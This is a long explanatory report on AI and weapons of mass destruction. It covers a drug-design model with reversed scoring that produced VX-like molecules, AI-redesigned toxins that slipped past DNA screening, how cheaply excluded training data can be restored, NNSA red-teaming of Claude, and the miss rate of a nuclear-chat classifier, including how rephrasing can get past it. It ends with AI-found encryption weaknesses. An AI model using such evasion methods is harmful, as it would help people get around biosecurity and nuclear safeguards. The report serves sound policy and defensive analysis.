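The laws on gun files and bomb manuals cover documents that somebody has already written. An AI design model contains no such document for a court to ban, but it can invent new designs whenever a user asks, although many of them will not work.

### A drug model with its scoring reversed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looked for new medicines with a model that generated molecules and scored them, adding points for a predicted effect on a disease and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. The company's scientists had thought little about misuse until a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak about it at a conference. As a test, they changed the scoring so that predicted toxicity earned points. In under six hours the model generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold.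 They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, none of which had been in the training data. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors described the test in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022).

The team did not make any of the molecules, or test whether they would be stable or whether a chemist could make them. Software had only predicted their toxicity. The list also gave 40,000 structures without instructions for making them. The reappearance of VX is the best sign that the scores tracked real toxicity, but it also means that the most credible results were substances weapons chemists already had.

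The researchers withheld the structures of the new molecules and the details of their model, but publishing their finding meant disclosing the idea of reversing the score. They warned that similar software and data were freely available, and suggested that developers offer such models through a controlled online service instead of as downloads.

The chemist Derek Lowe replied that anyone who wanted to cause havoc could save a lot of trouble by making a known nerve agent. This is a strong argument about terrorists but a weaker one about states, which might want an agent that is not on the lists inspectors and customs officers use.

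### Designed proteins and viruses

Biological design models learn from natural sequences of amino acids, the units of proteins, or nucleotides, the units of genomes. Once a model has learned to predict the missing or next unit in millions of these sequences, it can generate new ones or estimate whether a mutation will do damage. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) gives the example of esmGFP, a fluorescent protein that a model designed. Its sequence differs greatly from natural ones, yet it glowed when researchers made it.

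Evo 2, one of the largest genome models, was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides and can process a million at a time, according to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026). The same study found that Evo 2 could not distinguish random controls from the DNA elements that fold chromosomes into their working shape, so it is far from designing a human-like genome.

A small virus is much easier to design. In September 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported the first viruses with genomes designed by AI. They were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, modelled on a well-studied phage with 11 genes. The team built and tested about 300 designs, of which 16 worked. Some of the 16 outgrew the natural phage, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it, which could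 be useful in medicine. However, it took an experienced laboratory to find the few designs that worked.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The developers of Evo 2 excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Both are open-weight models, so their developers cannot filter requests or withdraw the models later. They tried instead to keep the models from learning the most dangerous material.

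*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some models learned from a full set of proteins, and others from versions of that set with viral proteins removed. The researchers then tested whether the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

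Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly changed their performance on anything else. The loss on viral tasks grew with model size. The researchers scored how well the models ranked mutations using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the order is entirely right and about 0 when a model guesses. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 with the filtered data. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with either dataset. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, and there was almost none on some other viral families.

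The safeguard was also cheap to undo. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins, the models regained almost all of their lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost under $80. By a standard rule of thumb, the retraining used less than half of one per cent of the computation needed to train the model originally. Between the two largest models, the cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the largest would cost less than $10,000.

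These tests measured prediction, and a model that predicts mutations well cannot necessarily design a dangerous virus. Anyone who wants to undo the exclusion also needs the missing data and some skill in machine learning. Excluding data is still the most durable protection yet found for open-weight models, according to Maiwald and colleagues, because other methods are even easier to reverse. Exclusion probably stops casual users and accidental misuse, but a competent team could get around it in a weekend. It would be harder to get around if the most revealing data were not public. The British government is considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities with large genome datasets, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

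### Access to the models

Removing the methods from a paper, as officials tried to do in the H5N1 dispute, achieves little when a model can generate the design. Governments and developers have therefore turned to the steps before and after design. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis as separate places to prevent misuse.

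Several leading AI companies recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, as Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Such restrictions are imperfect. The Star cites an April 2026 New York Times report that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons.

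Most specialised biology models have no such restrictions, since their developers usually release the weights. One possible compromise is a training method that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and offer the complete model only to trusted users. Researchers have tried this training method on language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

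Google DeepMind has taken another approach with SynthID Bio, a proof of concept described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. It puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without harming their function, so that a company asked to make one can tell where the design came from. But the mark identifies only designs from developers who add it, and a person planning harm would presumably choose a model whose developer doesn't.

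### A flaw that suppliers repaired before publication

A sequence on a computer is harmless until someone makes the molecule. Most laboratories order their DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each order with known hazards and check the customer. Governments can therefore control the physical production of DNA, much as they control uranium for nuclear weapons, although DNA is far cheaper and easier to make.

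In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer. Nearly all of the redesigned sequences passed the screening at four DNA companies. The Tech (2025) reports that the researchers showed their paper to the White House's biosecurity lead at a workshop that October, and that he advised them not to distribute it.

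They followed the advice and handled the problem as programmers handle a newly discovered software flaw, telling suppliers and screening specialists in confidence. The group tested the screening software on more than 75,000 redesigned proteins, and the software's makers then wrote and distributed an update. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025, two years after the workshop. The updated software still missed a small fraction of the variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

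The journal *Science* agreed to publish the paper without its most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material and sorts it by hazard. Researchers who want access must identify themselves and explain their purpose, and experts review each request. The agreement also provides for releasing material that is no longer dangerous and for finding another custodian if IBBIS closes. The US government's biosecurity board asked for this kind of controlled access in the H5N1 dispute but did not get it.

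The two years of secrecy achieved more than most secrecy in this field has, because the team knew the few people who needed the information, and those people could install a repair. There is no comparable repair for a list of mutations in a flu virus, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. The drawback is that other scientists cannot check the full results without permission from a private organisation. That seems acceptable for a set of hazardous sequences, as long as the reviewers answer quickly and do not favour their own colleagues.

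The screening software will also need further repairs. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that current software looks for proteins already known to be dangerous. Predicting whether an entirely new protein is dangerous is harder. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that AI agents may have made many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, and Alexanian helped to write the *Science* paper.

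### Rules on synthesis orders

DNA companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s, partly because a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without properly checking the buyer, and partly because scientists had by then rebuilt the 1918 flu virus from synthetic DNA. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened, but it took the companies' word that they did.

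President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research called for a replacement within 90 days. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main duties. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers have to

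- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified,
- confirm who the customer is,
- report flagged orders to the authorities, and
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with mock orders. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

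According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt, who warned about mirror bacteria, also approved, but thought that the 50-nucleotide threshold left a gap. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any.

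The policy's main weakness is that it applies only to federally funded research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek it. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover every supplier. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, signed an open letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want one, because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

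The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, includes a broader rule that would require every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) expects the EU to adopt the rule in 2027. An advisory group would also monitor biological risks from AI models, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*.

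Britain has only voluntary guidance, published in October 2024. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it tells suppliers to verify every customer's identity and ask for updated information every 18 months. The Star reported in August 2026 that ministers were considering a law. In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's defences, with up to £300 million from the state and companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

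| Place | Rule | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding and their suppliers | Loss of funding and up to five years' exclusion |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All makers and sellers | Up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody | None |

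No binding global standard exists for screening synthetic DNA orders. China has no national rules, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen. Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules can spread through trade, because American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. The November policy, issued after they wrote, weakens this argument somewhat, because a foreign supplier can comply by screening only the orders of federally funded customers.

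Partial screening gives less protection than its coverage suggests. Monrad and colleagues aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests. If nine in ten of the suppliers that screen would catch a given order, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail about 72% of the time, but one who knew which companies did not screen would never fail. Sentinel Bio therefore wants policies and disclosures to leave buyers unsure which suppliers are lax, which means that even this control on physical orders depends on keeping some information secret.

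### Whether laboratory skill is still the bottleneck

Many biologists think the need for laboratory skill is a bigger obstacle than these controls. A person with a perfect sequence still has to turn it into a working virus, and the history of the TEA laser suggests that written instructions leave out a lot. Recent trials have tested whether AI can supply what is missing.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate on a set of computer-based biology problems. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

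The laboratory results were much less striking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

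The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The models raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6, so they may have hindered participants slightly or helped them considerably. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable.

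The trial is good evidence that in 2025 a chatbot could not give beginners a virologist's skills over a summer. It provides little evidence about the people who might gain most from a design model, such as trained biologists who could test a design but don't have one. The barrier may also fall without anyone becoming more skilled, since contract research companies and automated laboratories will do the work for a fee. Sentinel Bio has begun a programme to safeguard these services, along with supplies of live pathogens and plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes.

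## Language models and nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act makes a nuclear weapon design secret as soon as it exists, whereas no American law makes the genome of a dangerous virus secret. A language model can answer a physics question by combining what it learned from millions of public documents, much as Howard Morland combined public information for his article on the hydrogen bomb. Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may therefore already apply to AI.

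### Whether an answer can be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson argue from the *Progressive* case that if Morland's combination of public facts could be Restricted Data, a model's combination could be too. They think a developer would very likely be liable if its model explained how to build a bomb. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to examine what its model produces.

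The Act's broad definition supports them. A model that repeats the Smyth Report discloses nothing secret. An answer that goes further is harder to classify, because models make plausible mistakes that neither the user nor the developer can tell from real secrets. Officials could tell, but taking action against a particular answer would confirm that it was right, as their affidavits did for Morland. The precedent is also weak, because Judge Warren's order binds no other court.

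### Who communicates the secret

The Act punishes a person who communicates Restricted Data. Software is not a person, so the offender would have to be the developer or the user. When a company runs a model on its own servers and sends the answer to a customer, the company is plausibly the one communicating, even though no employee has read the answer. A court might instead blame a user who drew the answer out with dozens of leading questions. But that user commits a crime only if they acquire the data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation, or pass it on with that intent or with reason to expect such a result.

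With an open-weight model, the user's own computer produces the answer, perhaps years after the developer published the weights. The developer has communicated a secret only if the weights already contained it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights might contain secrets. If people can retrieve nuclear secrets from public weights, the model, or the part that holds the information, could be "born secret" as soon as training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson think only the outputs might be secret if the developer can stop the model from revealing the information.

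This distinction makes sense as policy, but it is hard to find in the Act. A bomb drawing in a locked safe is still Restricted Data. If weights can contain Restricted Data, they contain it whether they are on a company's server or a public website, and the company's engineers have no right to possess it. A filter affects whether the company has communicated the data, but the weights would still contain it.

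It is also unclear what it means for weights to contain a design. A model that memorised a leaked document stores the design much as a file does. Another model might hold no secret but be able to work out the design by long calculation, like the Livermore physicists before they began. If being able to derive a design counted as containing it, any sufficiently capable model would be Restricted Data, even if nobody ever asked it about bombs. Zhang and Henderson recognise the difficulty and want the government to evaluate AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research, but they leave open when such a synthesis would become classified.

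### What the developer must know

A developer that doesn't intend any harm breaks the Act's main criminal provision only if it has "reason to believe" that harm will result. Zhang and Henderson point out that developers have supplied evidence against themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks it had warned of a year earlier. A court that followed Warren's reading of the phrase could easily find that a company had reason to believe in a harm it had predicted.

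This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. A company can make a forecast about future models without believing anything about what one customer will do with one answer. If it issued a warning and then built a filter, it has shown that it tried to prevent the harm. If courts treated warnings as evidence of guilt, lawyers would advise companies to stop publishing them, and the government would lose a useful source of information.

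An injunction would probably be more useful to the government than a prosecution, especially before an open-weight release, but it would raise the constitutional questions that the *Progressive* case left undecided.

### Whether federal law displaces state rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large models liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons that their models helped someone create. Governor Newsom vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the nuclear part anyway. The Atomic Energy Act already regulates the disclosure of nuclear secrets and, they write, has no savings clause, which would preserve state law, so courts may conclude that Congress barred the states from regulating such disclosure.

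The Atomic Energy Act would likely override a state rule on which nuclear facts a model may reveal, since a state doesn't know what is on the federal list of secrets. The Act is less likely to block liability after a disaster. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under Oklahoma law for plutonium contamination. SB 1047 relied partly on this kind of liability. The Act would not affect state rules on chemical and biological weapons.

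### Why a company cannot test for secrets alone

Testers can't tell whether a model has produced a nuclear secret unless they know the secret. AI companies generally have no right to hold Restricted Data, so they cannot write such a test or grade the answers. In its December 2024 report on the o1 model, OpenAI concluded from unclassified tests that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but acknowledged that a full evaluation would need the Department of Energy's involvement.

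The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, describes the same obstacle in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). Companies without realistic information about threats have trouble designing tests or deciding what level of capability should count as dangerous.

One solution is to have people who know the secrets test the model. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which means trying to make it give dangerous answers. The NNSA later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed that this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

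Besides testing its models, a company needs a way to recognise dangerous conversations among its ordinary customers. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. They used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

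Anthropic also had to keep its customers' private messages from the government, so it tested the classifier on artificial prompts instead of real conversations. It generated more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

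The arrangement let each side keep its secrets, but it limits what the classifier can do. The classifier looks for the signs the NNSA was willing to share, and the agency presumably withheld the most revealing ones. Like other filters, it also helps only where a company controls access to the model.

### The error rates behind 96% accuracy

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had labelled 96.2% of the test prompts correctly. It raised no false alarms, but Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted that it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts.

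The share of harmful prompts in the test, *h*, can be calculated from these percentages. If all the errors were missed harmful prompts, then 0.052*h* = 0.038, so *h* is about 73%. In a set of 300, that means roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones.

Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The results may also overstate the classifier's accuracy if its developers had already used some of the test prompts to adjust it.

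False alarms matter because hardly anyone who discusses nuclear physics with a chatbot is building a bomb. If 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects were real attempts at misuse, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms would depend on how often it wrongly flagged the other 999,900 conversations.

| Harmless conversations flagged | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
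|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 49% |

All three rates are consistent with Anthropic's test. Even at the lowest rate, slightly more than half of the flags would be false. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would need to run about 30,000 harmless prompts without an error.

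The classifier did raise false flags once Anthropic began running it on a portion of real traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Another system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified them as harmless. Reviewing flags this way is a reasonable response to rare misuse, because a false flag leads to another check instead of an accusation. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

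How serious the misses are depends on what the company does with flagged messages. If it only blocks them, a user who keeps rephrasing has an even chance of getting one message through in 13 attempts, at a 5.2% miss rate. If it investigates the account, repeated attempts make detection more likely, since the chance of missing two in a row is about 0.3%. Both figures assume that the misses are independent, but a user who finds wording that gets past the classifier once can probably get past it again.

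### What developers and governments reported in 2026

Developers publish much less about nuclear risk than about biological risk. Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a section headed "On radiological and nuclear risks", but the weapons thresholds that Anthropic (2026) applies to its autumn models, up to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, cover only chemical and biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI had already moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories it formally tracks to those it only studies.

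According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats these models as able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but does not think they can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. No comparable public finding exists for nuclear weapons. This is not evidence that the models are harmless, because a detailed result might itself be classified, and anyone who reported that a model had reproduced a secret would be telling readers where to look for it.

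The biological and chemical tests offer some indirect evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses and yields that were guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors than those who did not. If the same is true in nuclear physics, a novice would get a flawed design, while a trained physicist could use the model to save time.

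The US government also tests models, mostly by agreement with developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. NIST (2026), the centre's parent agency, states that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Experts from across the government can take part. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

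Officials could use classified tests to check a model against real secrets. They have not said publicly how often they do this for nuclear questions, and most of what they have disclosed is about hacking. CAISI's week-long study of Claude Opus 4.6 covered cyber capabilities, as does the classified assessment that President Trump ordered in June. Under that assessment, participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to the most capable models before releasing them to selected partners.

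The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for that assessment and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since their staff already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The same arrangement would suit tests of models' knowledge of nuclear weapons, which outsiders are even less able to check. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

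Voluntary testing also depends on good relations between a company and the government. In early 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology over a dispute unrelated to nuclear secrets. The company had refused to let the military use its models without assurances about mass domestic surveillance and weapons that act without human involvement. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology. Anthropic could keep running its classifier without the NNSA, but it would have no lawful way to update the indicators as models and users changed.

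### The Asilomar principles

More than 100 experts from universities, national laboratories, governments and AI companies met at Asilomar, California, on 8 and 9 April 2026 to discuss AI and weapons of mass destruction. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles that the conference's secretariat drew from the discussions.

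- AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons and never weaken them.
- People must keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- AI governance must support non-proliferation and strategic stability.
- Developers must assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as the risks grow.
- Those who use AI to monitor nuclear and biological activities must keep existing standards of evidence and protect sensitive information.
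- Governance must include all countries, and limits on access to dangerous capabilities should come with efforts to reduce the demand for weapons.
- Safeguards must prevent the use of AI for disinformation about these weapons or for attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The duty to assess models before release applies most directly to nuclear information, and the NNSA's work with Anthropic illustrates why a developer cannot fulfil it alone. Herzog and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies usually notice a new capability first but need weapons specialists to judge whether it creates a danger. They therefore want a permanent forum for both groups.

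The principles are not binding, set no thresholds, and include no guidance on how a company should test for secrets it isn't allowed to see. Taken literally, the first principle would also forbid a model from teaching nuclear physics well, because better-educated physicists slightly lower a barrier to building a bomb. The secretariat presents the principles as a first statement that it expects to refine. The recommendation to reduce demand for weapons is the most useful addition, since lower demand would still help if a secret got out.

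### Whether nuclear material is the real barrier

Zhang and Henderson themselves doubt that restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use models capable of reconstructing nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on the steps between having a design and building a weapon. The obvious one is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium.

The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar conclusion after workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025. It considers access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, the main bottleneck, and thinks protecting nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the capabilities of AI models. The Forum's members are AI companies, which have an interest in this conclusion. But the Nth Country Experiment supports it, since the design took far less effort than making the material would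 have. A model that produces such a design therefore helps with the easier part of building a weapon.

Even if material is the bottleneck, AI can still matter, because knowledge also helps people get material. The experts at the workshops were most concerned about theft from nuclear facilities and sabotage that releases radiation. They thought AI might help an attacker piece together a site's weak points from scattered public records, plan an attack, or deceive the staff. Civilian nuclear operators have long been open with the public, which was safer when a person had to request each document and compare them by hand. The government saw the same danger of combining public information in Morland's article, though that concerned weapon design rather than the layout of a site. A classifier trained to spot questions about weapon design might entirely miss questions about a site's weak points.

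States can make their own fissile material instead of stealing it, but this takes more knowledge than a first bomb design. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge designs but never built a working enrichment plant. A model that helped its engineers find out why their centrifuges kept failing could have been more useful to them than a bomb design, and much of that help would have been ordinary engineering advice containing no Restricted Data. Export officials and inspectors would be more likely to notice such a programme than one using stolen material, because it would still have to buy parts and build a plant.

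## Encryption weaknesses found by AI in 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. By then, the NSA had asked both companies to stop looking for more. No government or AI company has announced that a model worked out a nuclear secret.

News reports often confused these weaknesses with two sets of results that Anthropic had published in full.

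| Findings | Made public | What they concern | Effect on systems in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES | 28 July | A proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a standard cipher | None |
| Four lattice papers | 30 November | New standards meant to withstand quantum computers | None, because nobody could run the attack |
| Weaknesses found by unreleased models | 5 December, without details | Probably elliptic-curve cryptography | No immediate threat, according to the companies |

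### The attacks published in July

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break most of today's signature schemes. HAWK had survived two years of expert review in a competition held by the standards agency NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

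The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

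The attack halves HAWK's effective key length. For a small version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but restoring their intended strength would mean doubling the size of the keys, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, and they helped check the result. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers later withdrew HAWK from the competition. No deployed product used HAWK.

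The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for people who share a secret key. The version Anthropic studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack shortened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos made the best attack on seven rounds between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical because it assumes the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

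The model did almost all the work on AES. A researcher built software that let it propose and test ideas, but at first the model kept reporting that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. The researcher replied that models tend to assume this and need prompting. In the three days before the main discovery, the researcher sent only three substantive messages, which contained no mathematics and all urged the model to look for something new and worth publishing. The whole effort took about a week and again cost roughly $100,000.

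Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered a key. An attacker can test any practical method the same way, so the slow checking of theoretical results would not give defenders much protection.

Other models have similar abilities. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers tested five models on a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July. Each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes, and between six and twelve full-strength schemes in a harder group. Many governments, companies and criminal groups can also afford a $100,000 budget, though they would need a good enough model.

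Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of its July results. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate consequences, and suggested that academics, government and industry answer that question together. The company apparently faced a version of the question by October.

### The lattice papers of 30 November

In late November, rumours spread that an AI company had secretly broken widely used encryption. Anthropic then published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new standards ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both are "post-quantum", meaning they are designed to withstand a quantum computer. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

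An internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the results in the other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers, saw the papers before publication and called the attack "galactic", a term for methods that are faster in theory but need too much computation to run. Even against the weakest settings of the standards, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, compared with about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

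The panel found no new method for ordinary computers. It expects researchers to improve the quantum attack but considers it an open question whether the attack will ever be practical. It advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level a system supports, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run.

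Publishing these papers was sensible because nobody can use the attack, and designers now have years to choose larger keys or other methods. But the timing caused confusion, because the US government issued a warning about different discoveries two days later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to the lattice papers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that the NSA had referred to several companies and had left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance. On 5 December the companies confirmed that the warning and the papers were unrelated.

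### What the companies and the government disclosed

In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but they do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

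The public learned of the discoveries in stages.

- On 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. It mentioned discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government.
- The same day the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office issued a calmer joint statement. Eight technology companies backed the faster move, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, as Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported.
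- On 3 December NIST told organisations to speed up their plans and promised an earlier date for retiring the old standards.
- On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that the discoveries were theirs.

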